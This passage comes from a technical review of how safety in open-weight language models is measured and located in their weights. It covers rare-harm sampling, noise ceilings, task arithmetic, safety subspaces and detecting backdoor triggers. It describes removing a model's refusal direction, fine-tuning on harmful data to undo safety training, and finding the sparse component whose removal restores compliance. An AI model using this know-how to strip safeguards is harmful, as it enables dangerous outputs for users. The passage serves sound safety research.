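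Different judges may explain why the two studies appear to conflict. Fraser and colleagues found that further epochs made models no safer, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually recovered after the first two epochs. The first result relies on the compliance judge and the second mostly on Llama Guard. But the learning rates differed by a factor of ten, which could also explain the conflict.

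### Harms too rare to sample

If a model never complies in 100 attempts at a prompt, its true rate of compliance could still be as high as 3%. For a widely used model, even one harmful answer in 100,000 may matter, but finding it by ordinary sampling takes roughly 100,000 answers per prompt.

Logit Path Extrapolation reduces this cost with the help of a second model that has weaker safety behaviour. Its developers used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At each token, both models produce logits, the raw scores that become probabilities. The method mixes them:

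mixed logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (abliterated logits)

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the abliterated model at α = 0. The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until the mixture complies at least half the time. It then works back towards 1 with more answers per step, stopping when none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

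Suppose the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in α, so extrapolating this trend to α = 1 gives about 0.03%, or one answer in 3,200.

The developers tested the method on HarmBench prompts for which Qwen 3 4B had not complied once in 100 answers. The task was to identify which of these prompts eventually got a harmful answer, which the developers knew from collecting 100,000 answers to each. Logit Path Extrapolation matched ordinary sampling at this task while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete sampled answers). A ranking that would take 30,000 rollouts per prompt could then take about 1,000. This saving applies to sorting prompts and does not mean that the estimated rates are 30 times as precise.

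The evidence comes from one model and one altered copy. The straight line is an observed pattern that is not guaranteed to hold. The method could also miss a harm that the original model causes in a way the altered copy does not. Outsiders can apply the method to any open model for which they have a suitable variant. A base model might work as the variant, but the published test did not try one.

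### The noise ceiling

Anyone predicting safety scores from public weights or data needs to know how accurate a prediction can be, because every measured score is partly due to chance. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) describes comparing a model's score with the noise ceiling, the upper limit that noise allows.

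Write each model's measured score as a true value plus a deviation due to the training seed plus a sampling error, all independent of one another. A predictor that knows the true value exactly still misses the other two parts. The largest share of the variance it can explain is

C = V_true / (V_true + V_seed + V_sample)

where each V is a variance across models. For a harmful-answer rate p measured on n independent prompts with one answer each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the sampling variance as p(1 − p)/n. With 200 prompts and a rate of 20%,

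V_sample = 0.2 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.0008

which is a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between models, then V_true = 0.05² = 0.0025. Ignoring seeds for now,

C = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0008) ≈ 76%

A seed standard deviation of 3 points adds V_seed = 0.03² = 0.0009 and lowers the ceiling:

C = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0008) ≈ 60%

The highest correlation we can expect from a predictor is the square root of C, which is about 0.77 here. This corresponds to about 60% of the variance, so a method that explains 45% has captured three quarters of the variance we can expect to explain.

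A standard deviation of 3 points across seeds is plausible. Fraser and colleagues found results ranging from 73% to 82% across five seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, but this was their widest gap and includes some randomness in the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error on a 1,000-item benchmark unrelated to safety.

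The seed counts as noise for a predictor that has only the training recipe, which doesn't show whether a particular run was lucky. A predictor that also has the weights might be able to tell, because they contain the effect of the seed. In the example, this moves the 0.0009 from noise to signal and raises the ceiling to 81%. The formula also sets the ceiling slightly too low when all models answer the same prompts, since an unusually hard set of prompts then shifts every score together. It doesn't account for a biased judge, so a method that predicts the judge's mistakes very well can still score close to the ceiling.

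The ceiling can also come straight from data. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, took 18 post-training runs on two small base models and measured how much each run improved on competition mathematics problems that its base model rarely solved. For each base model, Duan split the runs into halves, averaged each problem's gain within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. If that correlation is r, the ceiling for the average of all the runs is

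C = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.68 between halves gives C = 0.81, which limits any predictor to a correlation of 0.90. Duan found a maximum of about 0.9 for both base models. Signals available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem, explained at most 30% and 24% of the predictable variance in the gains, but explained 54% and 58% of it in accuracy after training. If safety behaves similarly, predicting an aligned model's refusal rate will be easier than predicting the total effect, and success at predicting the refusal rate will be weak evidence of success at predicting the effect.

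Adapting this to safety scores requires choosing what to split. Correlating models' scores on two halves of the prompts detects sampling error, but a lucky training seed raises a model's score on both halves, so its effect looks like signal. To count seed variation as noise, the two halves must come from different training runs.

### How many prompts, samples and seeds

Sampling more answers to the same prompt reduces noise less on safety benchmarks than on many others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on tests of correctness, randomness in the answers usually adds more variance than the choice of questions. Refusals vary less from answer to answer: when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, an average of 97% of a prompt's 20 answers fell in the same category, refusal or compliance. Randomness in the answers therefore accounts for less than a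 quarter of the sampling variance, and the choice of prompts accounts for the rest.

The table continues the example and assumes that exactly a quarter of the sampling variance comes from the answers. With several seeds, the score is the average over the trained models.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt and model | Training seeds | Total answers | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 60% |
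| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5,000 | 89% |

With a single seed, the ceiling would not rise above 74% however many prompts were used. Wang points out that a training seed can shift the answers to many prompts at once, so its effect does not average out across them.

A reasonable rule is to use 500 to 1,000 harmful prompts, a similar number of harmless lookalikes, and five training seeds per recipe if the tester trains the models. By Miller's formula, detecting a 5-point difference between two models near a 20% harmful rate four times out of five takes about 1,000 prompts per model if each model gets its own set. It takes about 500 if both models answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. With one training run per recipe, a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds is enough by itself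 to give the difference between two recipes a standard error of 4.2 points. Five runs per recipe reduce that to 1.9 points.

One answer per prompt is enough at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and five at 0.7 or above. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority of five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single answer was one of the five. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under test. It is better to test at the temperature users will use and sample more answers.

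Outsiders cannot rerun a released model's training, so they cannot measure its seed variation directly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests instead using the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. This works only for the few models released with intermediate checkpoints, such as Olmo 3.

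## Estimating the change from the difference in weights

The simplest way to use the weight difference Δ to learn what post-training did is to add all or part of Δ to another model and measure how that model's behaviour changes. Researchers have made models safer this way, but have had much less success separating the safety part of Δ from the rest.

### One pair, step by step

Suppose someone has trained a medical model, with weights θM, from the base version of Qwen3 8B. The procedure is:

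1. Match the tensors. A model file stores its weights as named arrays of numbers, called tensors, and each one needs a partner of the same name and shape in the other files. Qwen3 8B has 252 large matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, as well as tables that convert tokens to numbers.
2. Subtract each base tensor from its aligned partner to get Δ.
3. Multiply Δ by a scale λ, which is 1 for the full difference.
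4. Add the result to the medical model, giving θM + λΔ.
5. Measure refusals before and after, with the same prompts, judge and settings, and include harmless prompts.

The estimated effect is

E(λ) = R(θM + λΔ) − R(θM)

When the target is the base model and λ is 1, E equals the total effect T, so this case can be used to test the code. E covers all of post-training because the safety component cannot be isolated from one pair of models. The target has to share the pair's lineage, because adding the weight difference to an unrelated model is not enough to transfer it.

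Models with matching names may not share a lineage. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, first computed the cosine similarity between the weights of the two models in each pair. It was at least 0.99 for seven official pairs of base and aligned models. But it was 0.00 between Ai2's OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning and the main release of its supposed base, so the two do not share a random starting point. Altaf then found a published mid-training checkpoint whose similarity to the fine-tuned model was 0.995. The mistake would have been easy to miss, because the singular values (explained below) of the wrong difference were about as concentrated as those of the right one.

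Rounding can also make the subtraction miss small changes. Developers usually release weights in bf16 format, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.12, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.0005 apart, so a change of 0.0001 may not show up in the file. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 39% of the entries in the preference-training difference and 52% of those in the reinforcement-learning difference were exactly zero. Each of these stages changed the weights by less than 0.5% of their size, compared with 9.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

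### Why addition might work

The estimate assumes that adding Δ does roughly the same thing to the medical model as to the base. Write δ = θM − θ0 for the medical training and f(θ) for a model's logits on some prompt. Then the assumption is

f(θ0 + δ + Δ) − f(θ0 + δ) ≈ f(θ0 + Δ) − f(θ0)

Logits are not a linear function of the weights, so this is only an approximation. But a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough change, and in Altaf's seven pairs post-training changed the weights by only 1% to 13% of their size.

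That explanation is incomplete. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned image-and-text models with their linear approximations and added several weight differences. Accuracy fell well below that of the ordinary models, so addition must also benefit from the non-linear part. The paper attributes the success of addition to weight disentanglement, meaning that different directions in the weights control behaviour on different inputs. For the medical model, this requires Δ to mainly change answers to harmful requests and δ to mainly change answers to medical questions. Addition is probably least reliable for requests that are both, such as a question about lethal drug doses.

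Refusal rates do not add, even if logits do. Suppose Δ raises the base model's refusal rate from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 81. If the logarithm of the odds rises in proportion to λ, half of Δ gives 50% and one and a half times Δ gives 98.8%. Adding all of Δ to a medical model that already refuses half of harmful requests would also give 98.8%, a gain of 49 points compared with the base model's 80. An outsider who reports only percentage points would wrongly conclude that the transfer had partly failed.

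### Task arithmetic and controlled differences

The procedure comes from task arithmetic, which researchers introduced in 2022. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its starting point. Adding a task vector to a model improved its performance on the task, subtracting it worsened performance, and adding several produced a model that could do several tasks. When four tasks formed an analogy (A is to B as C is to D), combining the vectors for three of them improved performance on the fourth, without any data from it. In the medical example, the base model is to the aligned model as the medical model is to a safe medical model.

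*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found a similar pattern inside the network, where the features of a model with two task vectors are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one vector each. The paper does not explain why adding features should produce a model that can do both tasks.

A task vector contains everything that changed in training, including tone, length and format. Work on steering by weight arithmetic in 2025 removed some of this by training two copies of a model, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite, and subtracting:

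w = θ₊ − θ₋

Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the changes common to both. In one test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse grade-school mathematics questions, then tried to make it refuse harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. Adding a refusal vector built from plainly harmful requests to the model's weights worked, but using the same data to steer its activations (its internal numbers as it processes text) did not. The tasks were fairly simple, and the checks for side effects were mostly multiple-choice questions.

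Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used a neutral control instead of an opposite. They had Claude Opus 5 write two collections of about 18,000 documents each. One showed characters and AI assistants acting on the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the other followed a handbook on careful work with no ethical content. They trained an adapter on each collection, from the same initial values, and took the difference:

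ΔW = B_C·A_C − B_K·A_K

C stands for the constitution and K for the control. Each adapter had rank 4, so their difference has rank at most 8. The adapters were trained on a base version of Qwen3.5 4B, and their difference was added to the aligned version without further training.

Control training alone made the model easier to jailbreak, as harmless fine-tuning often does, so subtracting its effect from that of constitution training strengthened the defence. Against attacks spread over several turns, constitution training raised the share of attacks the model resisted by about 15 points, and applying the difference between the two raised it by about 30. These figures cover both adapters and a related method that changes activations. Applying the difference also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused by 10 to 18 points.

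The logic is the same as for the safety effect S, but Lowet and Kurzeja could make the comparison only because they trained both adapters themselves.

### Scaling below and beyond the full difference

A scale between 0 and 1 applies part of the difference, and a scale above 1 extrapolates past the aligned model. If Δ includes a change that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, a larger scale should make it refuse them more firmly.

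Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, tested this on small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined operations with strings of symbols. Jain and colleagues labeled some combinations unsafe and trained the models to answer those with a single "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal. They subtracted the weights of an instruction-tuned model from those of the same model after safety training, so the difference did not include changes from general instruction training. They scaled this difference by factors from 0 to 1.5.

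For supervised safety training, scaling the weight difference by more than 1 made jailbreaks less successful with little loss on safe inputs. This trade-off did not appear for preference training or unlearning, which had already produced stronger defences. Differences from one method can also be added to models trained with another, and doing so made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks.

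The evidence from real language models is weaker. Jain and colleagues moved the weights of the base Llama 2 7B towards and beyond those of its chat version, again up to a scale of 1.5, and found that the activations for safe and unsafe instructions grew steadily further apart. This fits the idea that extrapolation strengthens safety, but they did not measure refusals or jailbreaks at those scales. The difference in weights between the two models also includes the effects of all of Meta's instruction training.

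Others have used extrapolation to reduce training. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) extends the line between two checkpoints and picks the scale by trial. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics and finds that AIME scores rise and then fall as the scale increases, because errors in the estimated direction grow with it.

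Extrapolation can improve a model's scores and still be a poor estimate of the weights that longer training would produce. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) used the first 75 steps of a run to predict the weights at later steps, up to step 500. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weight changes fell from 0.72 to 0.35 over that range, and by step 500 the predicted change was 2.7 times too large.

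The best λ also depends on the behaviour. When Altaf shrank the weight difference from Qwen3 0.6B's post-training to about three quarters of its size, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell by about 3 points, which could be due to chance. To estimate what the developer did, λ should be 1, or a value fitted on some models and checked on others. Choosing λ to maximise refusals is a way to design a safer model, not to estimate the developer's changes.

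### Splitting the difference by direction

If a single scale treats all of Δ alike, perhaps we can split it into parts and find the one that concerns safety. The usual tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the difference for one weight matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ1·u1·v1ᵀ + σ2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input pattern, v, by adding one output pattern, u, with a strength given by the singular value σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The vectors v are at right angles to one another, as are the vectors u. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the whole difference, and this total is often called the difference's energy.

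For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and

ΔW = diag(0.3, 0.1)

which changes the first weight on the diagonal by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The singular values are 0.3 and 0.1, with squares 0.09 and 0.01, so the first direction holds 90% of the energy. This does not show that it concerns safety. It might handle the formatting of answers while harmful requests activate only the second input. Keeping the first direction would then preserve 90% of the energy and none of the safety training.

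The decomposition can mislead even more. Suppose that general training alone would have produced diag(0.3, 0.3) and that the safety examples added diag(0, −0.2). The total is again diag(0.3, 0.1), so safety training acted entirely on the direction where Δ is smallest. Deleting that direction from Δ would set the second entry to 0, but without the safety examples it would have been 0.3, so the deletion would not undo the safety training.

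The leading directions are more informative if we know that training added one distinct behaviour. In the artificial-language models, Jain and colleagues found that unsafe inputs strongly activated the leading directions of the safety difference, while safe inputs barely did. Successful jailbreaks resembled safe inputs in this respect, which helps explain why they worked.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found the same in full-size models. They took the top 20 singular vectors from each of two matrices per layer, recorded the range of activation along each vector during ordinary conversations, and flagged any input outside that range. They tested this on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently when a hidden trigger appeared. Across nine kinds of such training, the method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered answers and falsely flagged about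 1% or fewer of ordinary conversations. It needed no examples of the trigger to choose the vectors.

They then applied the method to OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-training covered many subjects. In all three models, the conversations with the most extreme activations included many harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, which suggests that some leading directions are involved in safety. But these conversations also included marketing plans in OLMo and Llama, political ideology in Qwen, equations in Llama, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, especially in OLMo.

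For OLMo, whose training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan traced these topics to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations but only about 0.1% of its fine-tuning data, so how prominent a topic is among the leading directions is a poor guide to how much training it received. Some topics may also have been common in the test conversations, but that cannot explain why Llama's rate was only 0.5% on the same conversations.

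### LSSF and the low-rank safety subspace

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety of an aligned model depends on a small subspace in each layer, where a subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. It also argues that this subspace is separate from general ability and stays stable during fine-tuning. The paper's method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, uses the subspace to repair models that have become less safe after downstream training.

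They do not begin with the developer's Δ. They fine-tune the aligned model for three passes on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, which gives an unsafe model with weights θU. The safety vector is the way back:

δ_safe = θA − θU

To find the subspace, they run 128 harmful requests and the aligned model's refusals through that model and record the output of each linear layer. They apply SVD to these activations, not to any weight difference, and keep the r strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = U·Uᵀ then projects onto the subspace, removing everything outside it. In simplified form, the repaired model is

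θ′ = θ_D + α·P·δ_safe

where θ_D is the model after downstream training and α is a scale. The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions in P.

Zhou and colleagues choose r separately for each matrix with an entropy rule. A direction with share p of the energy contributes −p·log p to the entropy, and they keep enough directions to pass a set share of the total entropy. With singular values of 0.3 and 0.1, the first direction holds 90% of the energy but contributes only 29% of the entropy. The rule therefore keeps more of the weaker directions than an energy cut-off at the same percentage would.

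The table compares the method with RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety vector. The downstream tasks were sorting news articles (AG's News) and questions (Yahoo Answers) by topic. Each cell gives the accuracy on the task, then the refusal rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench, both as percentages.

| Model and task | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | 91 / 9 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 100 |
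| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 86 / 4 | 69 / 51 | 85 / 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions | 68 / 20 | 63 / 94 | 68 / 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 63 / 4 | 25 / 33 | 64 / 100 |

These are strong results for a repair method, particularly on Llama, where adding the whole vector did serious damage. They are weaker evidence for a separate safety subspace, because projection also changes the vector's size, and Altaf's scaling result shows that size alone can matter. A fair test would compare the projected vector with the whole vector scaled to the same size, and with projections onto random subspaces of the same rank. Accuracy at sorting articles also does not measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

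δ_safe also need not resemble the change made by the developer's safety training. Fine-tuning on five hundred harmful examples can add a new tendency to comply without reversing the original training. In that case, LSSF estimates how to undo a particular attack.

Other work supports a compact safety mechanism. *SafeSeek* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's refusals depended on a sparse part of the model. Without that part, the attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model largely kept its general ability. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing a fine-tuned model by writing the original model's refusal direction into its weights.

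*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) began safety training inside a subspace built from safety-related features, which gave a harm score of 1.17. Adding a penalty for leaving the subspace made the score slightly worse, at 1.24. This may mean that the subspace leaves out some useful safety changes, though the gap is small. Refusal may also need more than one direction, as *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) concludes from differences in activations between base and aligned models.

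### The case against a separate subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions taken from Δ are specific to safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the SVD of the difference between the base and aligned weights. Because this difference mixes safety with other changes, they also made a second one by fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

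They then trained the models further on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples. Harmful training did not change the weights along the top directions of Δ more than mathematics training did, which suggests that these directions are not specific to safety. For both kinds of training, the energy along the top directions rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions.

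Ponkshe and colleagues also tested how models behaved when only the part of each update along the top directions was kept. GPT-4o mini scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Harmful training raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 2.80 to 4.07. Keeping the top 75% of directions gave a score of 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two kinds of random choice. Across the models, they found that the top directions generally strengthened the effects of both mathematics training and harmful training, and concluded that these directions matter for learning in general.

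To see whether they could filter out harm, they trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics accuracy, and removing random directions lowered harmfulness about as fast. For Qwen 2.5 7B trained on the mixture, however, keeping only the top half of the directions gave a harm score of 1.60, compared with 1.46 and 1.48 for random halves, while mathematics accuracy was 75% or 76% in all three cases. This small difference in harm score might reflect something specific to safety, or it might be noise.

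A further test did not rely on the top directions of Δ being the right ones. Ponkshe and colleagues took the leading directions of two updates, as the columns of matrices Q1 and Q2, and computed

overlap = ‖Q1ᵀ·Q2‖² / min(k1, k2)

where k1 and k2 are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if they are at right angles. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should have shared it, since they push safety in opposite ways. But the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. For the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. Repeating the weight tests with DPO as the only safety training gave the same picture.

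The result for the safety-only models is more persuasive. Mathematics training and harmful training both started from the aligned model, which alone could make their updates similar, but neither has that advantage in the comparison with the safety update. However, the overlap measure is quite coarse, because it gives the same value for an update and its exact reverse.

Altaf trained a small Qwen model by DPO on real preferences, and again after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The overlap between the two updates was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two runs on real preferences. Cosine similarity, which depends on sign while overlap does not, was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between a real run and the swapped one. The runs shared some training pairs, which complicates the comparison,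 but an overlap that is low, or similar to the overlap between other runs, does not rule out a difference in what the models learned.

### How low is a low rank?

The idea of a safety subspace is appealing partly because fine-tuning seems to change only a few directions. Altaf argues that such claims mean little without comparison to a random matrix, since the same update looks very different under different measures.

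One measure counts the directions with a singular value of at least 1% of the largest. Another, the stable rank, gives more weight to the strongest direction:

stable rank = (σ1² + σ2² + …) / σ1²

For diag(0.3, 0.1), the count is 2 out of 2, but the stable rank is 0.10 / 0.09 = 1.1. A large random matrix with m rows and n columns has a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)², which is 1,024 when m and n are both 4,096. A stable rank of 400 for a matrix of that size would therefore be well below that of noise, though it might look high.

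Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B in several ways, using the same number of training tokens for the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs. The table gives the count and the stable rank as percentages of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

| Training | Count | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
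| Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia, words scrambled | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the pairs swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| None (random matrix) | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

Every update looks almost random by the count but far from random by the stable rank. Each has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Neither measure distinguishes instruction training from training on Wikipedia. The DPO model chose the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs and the swapped control chose it in 51%, but their updates have almost the same shape. Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update, which Altaf cannot explain.

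The general pattern also held in thirteen released pairs of up to 8 billion parameters, with stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. The pairs included models specialised in code or mathematics, and concentration did not distinguish the aligned models from the others.

Altaf then examined an argument by Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that post-training barely changes the effective rank of a model's full weight matrices and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf added random numbers to the base weights of Qwen3 0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The real update changed the rank by 0.13% and produced a working assistant. Effective rank therefore cannot distinguish a shallow change from a deep or destructive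 one.

Almost any fine-tuning produces a concentrated Δ, so finding one is not evidence that safety training made a compact change in the weights. The same question applies to LSSF's activations, because refusals resemble one another, and 128 similar answers on any subject might also occupy few dimensions. A matched set of harmless requests with equally repetitive answers would show whether they do.

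Altaf's controls were also limited to general instruction data, preference data that did not target refusals, and models with at most half a billion parameters. The controls show that the shape of an update does not identify alignment training, but they do not test whether safety training has its own direction. Cosine similarity did detect a difference between real and swapped preferences that rank did not.

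### Influence without exclusivity

Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish directions that influence safety from directions that influence only safety. Suppose one direction of ΔW has a singular value of 0.3, and that a harmful request activates it at 0.8 and a mathematics problem at 0.6. Removing it changes the layer's output by 0.24 for the harmful request and 0.18 for the mathematics problem. So even if the direction is essential for refusing, removing it may also damage the model's performance on mathematics.

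LSSF's repairs show that changes within a chosen subspace can restore refusals, and Ponkshe and colleagues show that the leading directions of Δ affect much more than refusals. These findings can both be true, especially since LSSF finds its subspace from activations on harmful requests, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not use to choose directions in the weights. A search that uses information about which prompts are harmful can find parts of the network that an SVD of Δ alone would miss.

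The papers conflict over whether safety is separate from general ability. Zhou and colleagues report that downstream accuracy survives the repair, and *SafeSeek* reports that general ability survives the removal of its safety circuit. On the other side, Ponkshe and colleagues compared every candidate subspace with random ones. The tests of general ability in the first two papers could easily miss a moderate loss, so neither proves that the component it identified affects only safety. Either way, an outsider who has only θ0 and θA cannot treat the leading directions of Δ as an estimate of the safety component.

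A better starting point is the controlled difference between Ai2's two versions of Tülu 3 8B, which were trained with and without safety data in the supervised stage. An outsider could take the leading directions of that difference and check whether harmful requests activate them more than similar harmless ones do. Repeating the check on two models that differ only in, say, their mathematics data would show how much of the pattern appears when any dataset is left out.

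Even this difference would contain much that is unrelated to safety. Altaf's two DPO runs on real preferences used different seeds and mostly different pairs, and their updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.084. At that similarity, the difference between two updates of equal size is about 35% larger than either update. If the unshared parts are independent from run to run, one would have to average about eleven runs before the shared part was as large as the remaining unshared part. Much of this variation may have little effect on behaviour, so a large difference in weights between two reruns need not mean a large difference in refusals.

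## Learning the transformation from many public models

Adding one model's weight difference to another assumes that post-training changes every model in much the same way. With many pairs of models from before and after post-training, researchers can instead fit a rule that computes the change from the starting weights. Such rules have made models safer that were not used to fit them. However, nearly all the evidence comes from pairs that the researchers trained themselves, so it is of little use for determining what upstream developers did.

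### Fitting a rule to many pairs

Suppose we have N pairs of models, with weights θ_i before training and θ′_i after it. We choose a family of maps T and look for the member with the smallest summed squared error:

minimise Σ ‖T(θ_i) − θ′_i‖² over all T in the family

We then apply the fitted T to a model that was not in the fit and compare the result with the real outcome.

If T adds the same numbers to every model, the best numbers to add are the average weight differences across the pairs. T could instead multiply every weight by a constant. In the earlier example, a weight went from 0.120 to 0.118, and either rule fits that change exactly. Suppose that in a second pair the corresponding weight goes from 0.300 to 0.296. The best shift is now −0.003, which misses both weights by 0.001. The best multiplier is about 0.986, which misses them by 0.0003 and 0.0001. Multiplication looks like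 the better rule, though a third pair would be needed to confirm it.

Even a useless map can seem to fit well because post-training changes most weights so little. In the pairs that Altaf measured, the change was 1% to 13% of the weights' size, so a map that does nothing still reproduces the aligned weights to within 2% in squared error. A more informative score divides by the size of the real change:

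relative error = ‖T(θ0) − θA‖² / ‖θA − θ0‖²

A perfect prediction scores 0 and doing nothing scores 1. A map that scores above 1 has moved the weights further from the target.

### A perfect fit from one pair

Suppose T multiplies a square weight matrix W on the left by another matrix A. If W is invertible, then

A = W′W⁻¹

gives AW = W′ exactly. This would be true even if W′ consisted of random numbers, so the perfect fit is no evidence that A describes what training does.

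Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

W = [2 0; 0 1], W′ = [2 1; 0 1], A = [1 1; 0 1]

Training added 1 to the top right entry. Suppose it makes the same change to a second model, from V = [1 0; 0 3] to V′ = [1 1; 0 3]. The fitted rule predicts AV = [1 3; 0 3], whose top right entry is 3 instead of 1. The rule's relative error is 0 on the first pair and 4 on the second.

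For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A has 16.8 million unknown entries, and one pair supplies as many equations. A second pair doubles the equations without adding unknowns, so it can show that the rule is wrong. A more flexible map, in which every new weight can depend linearly on every old weight in the matrix, can fit up to 16.8 million pairs perfectly, provided no "before" matrix is a weighted sum of the others. Researchers therefore have to restrict T severely.

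### Developers' own pairs

No published study appears to have fitted one transformation to developers' own base and aligned models and then tested it on a pair left out of the fit. The closest work looks for a pattern common to several released pairs. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, mainly compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with two models built on it: Alibaba's own Instruct version and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and found two regularities. Post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor α, and it rotated the input and output directions in nearly the same way. With Q for the shared rotation, the aligned matrix is approximately

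W′ ≈ α · UQ · Σ · (VQ)ᵀ

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data, did not fit this pattern when He and Cao compared it with the mathematics model.

Sharing one rotation and using a single α limits the changes the transformation can describe, whereas two separate rotations and a free set of singular values can describe any change to a square matrix. For a matrix 4,096 wide, this cuts the number of free parameters from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. But He and Cao computed the rotation, Q, from the post-trained model, so predicting an unseen aligned model would require a rule for Q. According to them, most of what the model learns in post-training is in the rotation, while α works more like a temperature setting.

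The pattern may also not be specific to post-training. For example, adding 0.02 to the top right entry of a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 rotates the output directions by 5.4 degrees and the input directions by 6.0, but changes both singular values by only 0.1%. Many kinds of small changes have this effect when singular values are close together, so the pattern should be compared with the effect of a random change of the same size. He and Cao also conclude that different kinds of post-training have equivalent effects on the weights. If so, this pattern cannot be used to distinguish safety training from other post-training.

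Two simpler lines of work also use developers' pairs. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) scales the difference between the instruct and base weights by nine values from 0 to 1, for several open models. This requires both sets of weights, so it cannot predict a missing one. *GIFT* (2026) cites work that applies the weight difference from a single pair to the next model version, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. That work tries a fixed rule on a new base model, but it aimed to transfer general capabilities, not to estimate safety training.

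### Why different lineages are hard to combine

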